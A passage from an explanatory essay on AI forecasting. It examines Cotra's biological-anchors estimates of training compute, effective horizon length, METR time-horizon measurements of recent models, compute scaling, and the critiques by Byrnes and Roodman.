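Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general data, and this could replace much of the long-horizon experience it needs. A reader of Cotra's draft tried to estimate the saving with a formula for how well training on text carries over to writing computer code:

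1. The long task needs 1e13 data points, and its horizon is 1e7 times longer than that of pretraining. If M is the compute needed to train a model of Cotra's central size on short tasks, training it only on the long task takes 1e7 × M.
2. By the formula, pretraining replaces 19,000 × D^0.18 × P^0.38 data points, where D is the number of data points from the new task and P is the number of parameters.
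3. Larger models transfer more, so the developer makes the model c times larger than Cotra's 3e14 parameters. To get nearly all of the 1e13 data points from transfer, it needs D = 7.7e17 × c^−2.1.
4. Pretraining the larger model takes c^1.8 × M, and the reader put the long task at 7.7e11 × c^−2.1 × M. The sum is lowest when c is 1,163, at about 6e5 × M.

This would reduce the compute needed about 16-fold. The reader warned that the constants for code might not apply to other tasks or to such large models.

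The calculation also leaves out the extra compute that a larger model uses on the long task. A model that is 1,163 times larger performs 1,163 times as many FLOP per subjective second, both there and in pretraining. Including this raises the long-horizon part from 2.8e5 × M to 3.3e8 × M, which is 33 times as much as training without transfer. Making the model larger then never reduces total compute. At the original size, pretraining replaces about 13 percent of the long-horizon data by the formula, so compute falls by about 13 percent instead of 16-fold.

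A formula for learning to write code from examples may be a poor guide to reinforcement learning, though, and actual training runs suggest far larger savings. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning after pretraining. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of the compute for pretraining. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.)

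DeepSeek's reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. If every data point had needed a horizon of 10,000 tokens, Cotra's assumption would have multiplied pretraining compute by 10,000. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero actually added less than 4 percent, because the model had already learned most of what it needed from text. Developers have since used much more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Ten times R1-Zero's share would still be only 38 percent of pretraining compute.

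Khatri and colleagues also studied how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For a fixed model and set of training problems, the share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

**share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ [1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B]**

C is the compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the results at 100,000.

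Unlike Cotra's formula, this curve has a ceiling that more compute cannot raise. With B at 1, a model makes 91 percent of its possible gain by the time compute reaches ten times C_mid. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover the study, notes that letting the model write longer answers raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. A longer horizon can therefore affect a model's final performance as well as the compute needed to train it. A much larger model also matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer who needs performance above the ceiling has to change the model, the data or the method.

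### Measuring the horizon

Using any of these results in a forecast requires a value for H. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, the Epoch AI review, describes two ways to estimate it. The first is to fit scaling laws to the task itself, which takes many well-tuned training runs. Even leading laboratories have made mistakes in such experiments, and the result applies only to the training method used. The second is to reason about how soon the task gives feedback, which probably overestimates H.

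Timing an AI agent at work does not solve the problem, because the length of a run depends partly on how badly the agent performs and can fall during training even if the task stays the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Repeated mistakes can also make an agent take 80 operations on a task that requires 20.

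In the discussion below the Epoch AI review, its author doubted that refining the estimate of H was worth the effort and preferred to keep a broad range of horizons. The review also proposed training a model on one task with several methods and reward horizons. The experiments with staged training and subgoals have since done part of this, and show that the training method can determine whether a model learns a long task.

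### Which form fits the evidence

For a fixed task with frequent rewards, the best-supported formula for training compute is a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon length. A derivation and an experiment both support it, though the experiment used only one artificial task. At very long horizons, the constant becomes negligible, so simple proportionality is a reasonable approximation. If rewards are so rare that the model almost never succeeds, both formulas underestimate the compute needed.

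But developers rarely train a model on a long task from the start, and the evidence from language models favours a cost that pretraining and curricula strongly reduce. An estimator can represent this by adding up separate phases, each with its own horizon and number of data points:

**Train FLOP = F × (H₁ × N₁ + H₂ × N₂ + …)**

For Cotra's central model, a first phase with 6.5e14 data points of one second each takes 6.5e30 FLOP. A single data point that lasts a subjective year takes 1e16 × 3.15e7, or about 3.2e23 FLOP. The total then depends on how many of these the model needs:

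| Year-long data points in the second phase | FLOP for that phase | Compared with the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3e27 | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 3e29 | 5% |
| 100 million | 3e31 | about 5 times as much |
| 6.5e14 | 2e38 | about 30 million times as much |

The last row follows from Cotra's assumption if every data point takes a year. The experiments with staged training and imitation used hundreds or thousands of long examples, which would put the cost near the top of the table. However, their longest tasks took hours, and many of the models learned from a stronger model. Nobody has measured how many examples a model would need for a skill that it can learn only from the results of a year's work.

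## Checking the estimates against today's models

Nobody has trained a model on thousands of year-long tasks, but developers have trained many models mostly on feedback that arrives within seconds. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured the length of the tasks those models can complete. If they could complete only tasks about as long as their training feedback took to arrive, Cotra's case for long horizons would be strong.

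### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary mean.
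2. METR connects an AI model to software tools and has it attempt every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at any task length.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half.

The curve has this form:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ T)^b]**

Here t is the time people take to do a task, T is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent. These imply that b is about 0.6, so success falls slowly. On the same curve, the model has about a one-in-three chance of completing a 40-hour task.

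The hours measure how long the tasks take people. An AI system usually finishes several times faster, partly because it often writes a program in one go. The 50 percent success rate is an average over tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest values

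The table combines Metavert's figures with those in Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, for the older OpenAI models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
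| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | about 16 hours | about 4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – |

The Mythos Preview figure at 50 percent and METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy both come from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information's account of those results, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year.

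The doubling time depends on the starting date and the tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. The new set lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57 percent and raised the GPT-5 estimate by 55 percent.

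### What the tasks leave out

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take people eight hours or more, because long tasks are expensive to time, and it estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not tell how much longer a task the model might be able to handle. The 95 percent confidence interval for its 12-hour estimate runs from about 5 to 61 hours. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with that set and has since added much longer tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long and that their topics were public, so a developer could improve a model's score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

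METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so that a computer could grade them. Most projects that take people months also require working with others. METR (2026) concludes that its tasks don't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or would need a manager's feedback.

The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

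Horizons on real work are also much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's coding agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of a little under three hours, about one-fifteenth as long as GPT-6 Astra's on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 percent horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

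Part of this gap comes from how people estimate how long a task takes a human. A specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than the capable newcomers METR hires, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. Adjusting for this would still leave a gap of three or four times at the 80 percent level.

### Time horizon and effective horizon length

METR's measure and Cotra's H are both amounts of time, and both have "horizon" in their names, but they describe different things:

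| | METR time horizon | Effective horizon length, H |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | a finished system | a training process |
| Counts | the time people need for a task | the experience a model needs for one data point |
| Unit | human working time | subjective seconds |
| Use | comparing abilities | estimating training compute |

A model can complete tasks much longer than its training horizon, H. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly on next-word prediction, with an H of about a second or less, and it could complete tasks that take people four minutes (its time horizon), roughly 240 times as long. GPT-3.5 trained in much the same way but had a time horizon of only 30 seconds, so the time horizon grew eightfold without requiring an eightfold increase in H.

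Developers also can't have used a week-long task for every data point when training today's models. A 40-hour work week corresponds to 144,000 subjective seconds, or 720,000 tokens. If each of Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion data points had been a task of that length, training would have taken about 2e30 FLOP, or more than 40 years on a one-gigawatt data centre of Rubin chips. Developers have reached week-long time horizons with far less compute than that.

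### Did longer training tasks produce the longer abilities?

GPT-4's four-minute time horizon came mostly from next-word prediction, but the later growth from minutes to days might not have. METR suggested in a 2025 paper that horizons may have grown faster since 2024 because developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to take many actions in a row, rewarding them for the final result. The timing fits this explanation, since the first large jump after GPT-4 came with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the average since 2019.

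Feedback became slower in this period, and on long software tasks the delay is now well inside Cotra's medium range. Progress has been fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models are weaker at the kind of work where Cotra expected slow feedback to matter.

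This reply is a good reason not to extend the GPT-4 example to every skill. It gives weaker support to Cotra's compute estimate, which multiplies all of training by the average horizon. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used little compute compared with its pretraining. Later models have used more compute for reinforcement learning, but the leading companies do not publish how many long attempts their models need. METR's researchers also acknowledged that the faster growth could be a one-time boost from easy improvements. If the growth comes from shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, it should slow once there is little left to shift.

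### An explanation that links the two horizons

In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project uses Cotra's H to explain why AI systems have a METR horizon at all. People who struggle with a hard task usually do better with more time, whereas AI systems' scores level off. Unlike a bad programmer, who writes bad programs of any length, an AI system may write a good short program but a bad long one. The project attributes this to the shortage of long tasks in AI training. On this account, METR horizons grow as companies add longer tasks, increase pretraining compute and get models to learn more from each example.

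They also expect growth to speed up. People handle a twenty-year project by dividing it into stages, remembering what they have done and learning what they need as they go. A model that had mastered these general skills could apply them to a project of almost any length. Going from one second to one day should therefore require more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, though each is roughly a 100,000-fold increase.

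This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't give a rate for converting H into a METR horizon. The two can be far apart, as GPT-4's ratio of 240 to one shows, and the ratio should rise as models improve if general skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. The contrast with people is also based more on everyday observation than on METR's data. METR's human testers had a measured horizon of only about an hour, which the forecasters attribute to people giving up on artificial tasks for limited pay.

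### Time horizon as a function of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, leave out H and relate METR's measure directly to computing power. They begin with an unspecified function f:

**Y = f(A × C)**

Y is the 50 percent time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

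**growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β**

A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means new ideas become harder to find faster as algorithms improve. If experimental compute (E) grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithms (A) settles at λ ÷ β times that rate, where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast.

Let γ be the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1 percent more effective compute. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute, then:

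**growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of total compute**

From 2019 to 2025, both time horizons and compute grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model requires γ to be constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of horizons. These rates are logarithmic, so horizons that had been growing fourfold a year would instead double each year.

To test whether γ is constant, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms, so they used the different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for both families and all the benchmarks accounted for 91 percent of the variation that remained after they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. Adjusting for the poor balance of size and data in some models raised this to 95 percent. They estimated γ at 0.454. Two families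 are a small sample, and the line levelled off somewhat at the top.

With γ at 0.454, ten times the effective compute makes METR's time horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the effective compute. In Cotra's formula, doubling H only doubles training compute. With fixed algorithms, going from a METR horizon of one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours would take almost 20 million times as much compute, compared with 2,000 times if compute grew in proportion to the horizon. A forecaster who enters a METR horizon into Cotra's formula as H would therefore misinterpret the horizon and use the wrong exponent.

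In practice, better algorithms provide much of the increase in effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates in an appendix that they multiply it by 3.5 each year, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the forecast, this slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50 percent success from 2029 to 2033, and the same horizon at 80 percent success by seven years. If γ falls as compute grows, and there is weak evidence for this in the data, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50 percent success increases from two years to seven.

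The week-long horizon seems to have arrived already, before any slowdown in compute, but the pace since then is hard to reconcile with the model. A 7-month doubling time multiplies horizons by 3.3 a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies them by 10, which is nearly twice the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, the growth rate of compute would have nearly doubled too. Instead, the largest computing capacity Epoch AI has recorded in a single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2024, though this is only a rough proxy for a company's total research compute.

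A burst of progress from reinforcement learning could explain the difference, since the formula describes only steady growth. AI systems that do part of the research could also explain it. The model assumes that compute, not labour, limits progress in algorithms, so in the model AI systems can't speed up their own development without more hardware. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it.

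### Cotra's prediction about video games

Cotra's small worked example can be compared with real models more directly, because it names an ability and a price. She estimated that training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person would take about 2e25 FLOP. (The misprint in her formula would raise this to about 4e26.)

By 2024, developers had trained models with more than 2e25 FLOP. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 3.6e25 FLOP. Models of that generation did not learn games the way people do. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project recommended watching Anthropic's Claude play Pokémon. Claude spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, repeated earlier actions and got stuck in loops.

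By late 2026, at least one model had this ability, at least for simple games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and its designers compare the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9 percent. The games are turn-based and use a small grid, so the result does not cover fast games such as StarCraft.

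OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute behind leading models was growing four to five times a year. Two years of such growth from Llama 3.1 would give 6e26 to 9e26 FLOP, roughly 30 to 45 times Cotra's figure. By this rough calculation, her estimate was about one and a half orders of magnitude too low for the model that reached the score, which is a small error for a method whose totals span many orders of magnitude. The misprinted formula would make her estimate appear correct to within a factor of about two.

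The total is a better match than its parts:

| | Cotra's game-learning model | Largest Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3e9 | 4e11 |
| FLOP per subjective second | 1e11 | 4e12 |
| Experience in training | 7 million years | 95,000 years |
| Training compute | 2e25 FLOP | 3.6e25 FLOP |

Llama 3.1 used 40 times as much computation per subjective second as Cotra's model but almost 80 times less experience, so the differences largely cancel in total compute. Llama's total also includes adjusting the parameters, which triples the compute. Llama learned from text, with feedback after every token, whereas Cotra imagined a small network that played games for millions of years and got one data point per hour. GPT-6 Astra learned games as one skill among many, so a network trained only for games might have needed much less compute than Astra did.

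## Estimates that bypass the horizon question

A forecaster who distrusts every estimate of H can try one of three biological anchors in Cotra's report that require no choice between short, medium and long horizons. The lifetime and evolution anchors take the total training compute directly from biology, so they don't need H. The genome anchor uses Cotra's formula but sets H to about one generation and takes the number of parameters from human DNA.

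| Anchor | Quantity taken from biology | H | Median, FLOP | Weight in Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | left out | 1e28, after adjustments | 5% |
| Genome | bytes of DNA, used as the number of parameters | 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Evolution | computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | left out | 1e41 | 10% |

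Most of the remaining weight went to the neural-network estimates, which do depend on the horizon.

### One human lifetime

A brain that performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, uses 1e24 FLOP in total. At Cotra's 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that much computation cost $10 million. The total includes any wait for feedback, because a person who learns from a year-long project spends one of those 32 years on it.

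Cotra doubted that a machine could learn so efficiently, and multiplied the figure by about 1,000. She had several reasons:

- GPT-3 and AlphaStar had already needed far more experience than a person gets, and she did not expect more capable models to need much less.
- A model with a higher F than the brain would also need more data.
- In Christiano's comparisons of devices with their natural counterparts, the devices typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make, but used only 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. Cotra thought training was more like manufacturing.
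- Infants may inherit knowledge that a model has to learn.

She called the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary and gave it a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a longer tail on the high side. This put the median at 1e27 FLOP.

Cotra next adjusted the lifetime distribution to account for what companies had already done. Training AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. If a few orders of magnitude more compute were enough for a transformative model, she expected that some company would already have trained one, or at least trained models with a huge economic impact. She therefore ruled out totals below 1e23 FLOP and kept the original probabilities for those above 1e27. In between, she reduced the probabilities gradually on a logarithmic scale, so that 1e25 kept half its original probability. This removed about 30 percent of the distribution and moved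 its median to 1e28.

The anchor also implied that the value AI adds each year would jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, and economic growth from 3 percent to 30 percent, with no stage in between.

Cotra saw two ways the anchor could be right, though she thought both were unlikely. A fairly small model, with an F of 1e11 or 1e12, might be enough if it could learn from feedback that arrived within 1 to 10 seconds. Alternatively, researchers might quickly find a way for a brain-sized model to learn from far less data.

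### The genome

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, and Cotra allowed one parameter per byte, or about 7.5e8 parameters. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, a much smaller space than all possible brains. The resulting model still uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second but has 400,000 times fewer parameters than her central model.

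Cotra assumed that the search would select for an ability such as efficient learning, which takes about a generation to show itself. She treated every horizon from 1 to 32 years as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, which gives a median of about 1.7e8 seconds, or 5.5 years. Her median total then implies:

3e33 ÷ (1e16 × 1.7e8) = about 1.8e9 data points

That is a little over two data points per parameter. The constants from her worked example would give about 28 per parameter and a total of nearly 4e34 FLOP.

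On one interpretation, researchers would design a network with only 7.5e8 parameters that performs about 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second, compared with 30 for Cotra's central model. Cotra was sceptical because researchers would need to know much more about how to build a brain from so few instructions. If such compact designs were easy to find, developers would already be using them to save compute. Nobody knew whether gradient-based training could find good settings for them, either.

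She found another interpretation more plausible, in which developers train an ordinary large network and the genome indicates only how many long examples the network needs. If 1.8e9 of the central model's 6.5e14 data points last 5.5 years and the rest last one second, only about one in 360,000 is long, and the average H is about eight minutes, within Cotra's short range. The long data points still account for more than 99 percent of the compute.

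Cotra tested the genome anchor on her smaller problem of learning an unfamiliar video game. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so with one data point per parameter and an hour per data point, training would take 1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP, which would have cost less than $3 million in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that could learn this way, which she considered substantial evidence against the anchor.

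### All of evolution

The evolution anchor assumes that training a transformative model takes as much computation as all the nervous systems in its evolutionary history performed:

1. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds.
2. Cotra assumed that about 1e21 animals were alive at any time, and that the average one performed about 1e4 FLOP/s, like a nematode worm. Together they performed 1e25 FLOP/s.
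3. Over the whole period, this comes to 1e16 × 1e25 = 1e41 FLOP.

(*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 1e45, which is the retrospective's figure and not Cotra's.)

As with the lifetime anchor, this estimate doesn't need H, because the 600 million years already include every generation's wait for feedback. Cotra thought a developer could probably do better than evolution. The number of animals depends on how many a habitat can support, not on how many an efficient search would need, and luck often decides which of them survive. AlphaStar's training used less computation than the animals in the evolution estimate performed in a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

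Cotra left the evolution anchor at 1e41 FLOP partly because it might also be too low. It omits the precursors of neurons, the chemistry inside cells, and the physical world that a developer might have to simulate for the animals to live in. She put the chance that this much computation or less would be enough at 90 percent. That includes an 80 percent chance that her long-horizon estimate or less would be enough, which left only 10 percent for the evolution anchor.

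### Byrnes's case for the lifetime anchor

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks evolution is the wrong comparison for AGI development. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to code written by engineers, who take the place of evolution. He compares a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult to the trained model.

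Byrnes's comparison removes the main reason for assuming long horizons, which was that training might have to search for a good learner. Here people design the learner and it adjusts itself continually, so months of learning contain a huge number of data points instead of one.

Byrnes argues that engineers usually work this way. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not use an evolutionary process to design their aircraft. People also designed the standard learning algorithms by hand, leaving at most a few settings to automated search. He thinks automated search works best for programs that need little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, need a lot of compute, sometimes weeks on a supercomputer, and rest on fairly simple principles.

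He acknowledged that training had given GPT-3 a limited ability to learn, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough. But GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that ordinary training can produce a capable learner, although it doesn't show that such a model could keep learning on a job for years.

In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021), Byrnes worked out what would follow from four assumptions: human intelligence depends on a special learning algorithm, the algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, people can understand it, and someone will eventually discover it. He thought it plausible, meaning more than 25 percent likely, that training would then cost less than $10 million. He also thought it plausible that developers would need less than ten years to turn the discovery into widely used systems. He did not argue that the assumptions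 were true, and said he did not fully believe them.

Byrnes also objected to Cotra's factor of 1,000. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into the FLOP/s a computer would need, so adding a penalty for human engineering counts the inefficiency twice. Byrnes expected the right factor to be below one. For example, a circuit of 30 neurons might only send a wave of activity round a loop. A programmer could replace it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave, which takes far less computation than simulating the neurons.

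The objection holds for a program that learns as the brain does. Cotra's factor applied to the methods of 2020, which learned much less efficiently, and she had explicitly set aside the kind of breakthrough that Byrnes assumed. Their estimates differ mainly because they are for different algorithms.

### What infants start with

A lifetime of learning may not be a complete training run, because animals are born with abilities they did not have to learn. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* gives the examples of spiders that spin webs and whales that swim soon after birth. Human infants may have a similar head start. If part of the training happened through evolution, the 1e24 FLOP estimate leaves it out.

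The genome is too small to contain a list of the brain's connections. At one byte per synapse, the list would take 1e14 to 1e15 bytes, at least 100,000 times the size of the genome. DNA must instead contain compact rules for building a brain, which supports Byrnes's comparison with code. But finding a short set of rules can still take an enormous amount of computation, just as guessing a short password can take a long time.

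Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe evolution's effect on learning as choosing a network's starting point. This differs from the usual genetic algorithm, in which networks improve only through selection and learn nothing during their lifetimes. If evolution mainly provided a good starting point, the compute needed for training depends on how much of that starting point engineers can design and how much they have to find by search.

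### Roodman's two levels of training

In *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2021), the economist David Roodman proposed including both kinds of learning in one estimate. He describes an inner level that trains a model's parameters and an outer level that trains its hyperparameters, the settings that control how it learns. The inner level corresponds to learning within a lifetime in biology and to a training run in AI. The outer level corresponds to evolution across lifetimes and to researchers' search for a better design. Each training run makes a huge number of small updates but counts as only one step in the outer search.

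In its simplest form, the total is:

**Total FLOP = number of lifetimes in the outer search × FLOP per lifetime**

Dividing each anchor by 1e24 FLOP shows how many human lifetimes of computation it allows:

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Equivalent human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before adjustments | 1e24 | 1 |
| Lifetime, with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 1e27 | 1,000 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3 billion |
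| Evolution | 1e41 | 1e17 |

The comparison is especially close for the genome anchor, where a single data point takes 1.7e24 FLOP, or nearly two human lifetimes of computation. The horizon question therefore becomes how many lifetimes a developer must try before finding a good learner. Byrnes thought one or two full-length runs might be enough, along with many smaller experiments, because OpenAI had chosen GPT-3's settings by extrapolating from smaller models. A hundred full-length runs would take only 1e26 FLOP.

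Companies' research spending is a rough measure of this outer search today. Epoch AI compares the cost of final training runs with total spending on research compute at companies including the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai. However, these companies start from algorithms that others developed, so their spending covers only the latest part of the search.

Roodman also criticised Cotra for combining her anchors by taking a weighted average of their distributions. He argued that if the anchors all measure the same quantity, a forecaster should multiply the distributions, which favours values that fit all of them. Multiplying two equally wide bell curves centred on 1e27 and 1e41 gives a single peak at 1e34, even if each curve makes that value unlikely. He offered this mainly as a reason to look for one framework that reconciles the anchors.

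Readers of *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a forum post that quotes his summary, objected that the anchors are competing hypotheses. They argued that the first transformative model cannot need both a short horizon and a long one, so multiplying those distributions makes no sense. They are right about Cotra's method, but their objection doesn't affect the two-level model, which replaces the competing totals with a single unknown number of lifetimes.

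### The largest training runs

Developers passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP years ago. Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4, from 2023, among the models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. It dates the first model above 1e26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3, to February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. In autumn 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. That run used about 5e26 FLOP, or 500 times the lifetime figure.

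Larger runs may have gone unreported. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 would put the largest run of late 2026 at about 5e27 FLOP, more than five times the rough GPT-6 Astra estimate, which started from Llama 3.1.

Developers have the hardware to pass 1e27 FLOP. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Jaeho Lee (2025) writes that the largest data center could complete more than 20 such runs each month. Each run takes more than 1e25 FLOP, so the data center could perform 1e27 FLOP in less than five months. Lee expected the largest site to have more than twice that capacity by the end of 2026.

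Cotra's adjusted figures assume the methods of 2020, so comparing them with later runs means adjusting for better algorithms. If training has become three times as efficient each year, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports, the gain over five years is 3⁵, or a factor of 243. Grok 4's training would then be equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 methods, well above both 1e27 and 1e28. If efficiency rose only 30 percent a year, closer to what Cotra expected, it would be equivalent to about 1.9e27 FLOP, between the two figures.

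### What these runs show

Training runs far above 1e24 FLOP have not produced a model that makes the world economy grow by 30 percent a year. Companies take time to put new models to use, so growth lags behind what models can do, but this is still strong evidence that the standard methods of recent years cannot match what a human upbringing achieves with the same amount of computation.

Passing 1e27 or 1e28 is weaker evidence against the lifetime anchor, because half of each distribution lies above these medians. If runs equivalent to 1e28 have failed, the anchor loses about half its probability. Its weight would then fall from 5 percent to a little under 3 percent, assuming the other anchors lost no probability.

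The models resemble one of the possibilities that Cotra considered unlikely. Kimi K2.5, which has an F of 3.2e11 and gets mostly immediate feedback in training, is close to the small, short-horizon model that she thought could make the lifetime anchor right. Such models are already far more useful than her longer-horizon estimates would suggest, but they became useful without learning as efficiently as people do.

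The conclusion drawn from companies' behaviour has held up so far, since 1e24 FLOP was not enough with the methods companies had. But the fact that no one had done larger runs by 2020 was weak evidence about what those runs could achieve. At Cotra's price, a run of 1e25 FLOP would have cost about $100 million. Several companies could have afforded it, but none had tried, even though models trained at that scale later proved commercially valuable. Companies may not have known that such a run would pay off, or they may not have known how to do it.

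Developers have since tried many runs above 1e25, so forecasters can now judge that range from results instead of guessing why nobody had tried. These results do not test Byrnes's version of the lifetime anchor, because it depends on an algorithm that nobody has discovered. If someone discovers it, computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. The data centre Lee describes could perform more computation in one month than 200 human brains do in 32 years.

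## Turning the inputs into a date

The anchors give a range of estimates of the compute needed for training with 2020 methods. To get a date from them, Cotra judged how likely each anchor was to be right and projected how much compute a developer could afford in each later year.

### Combining the anchors

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
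| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
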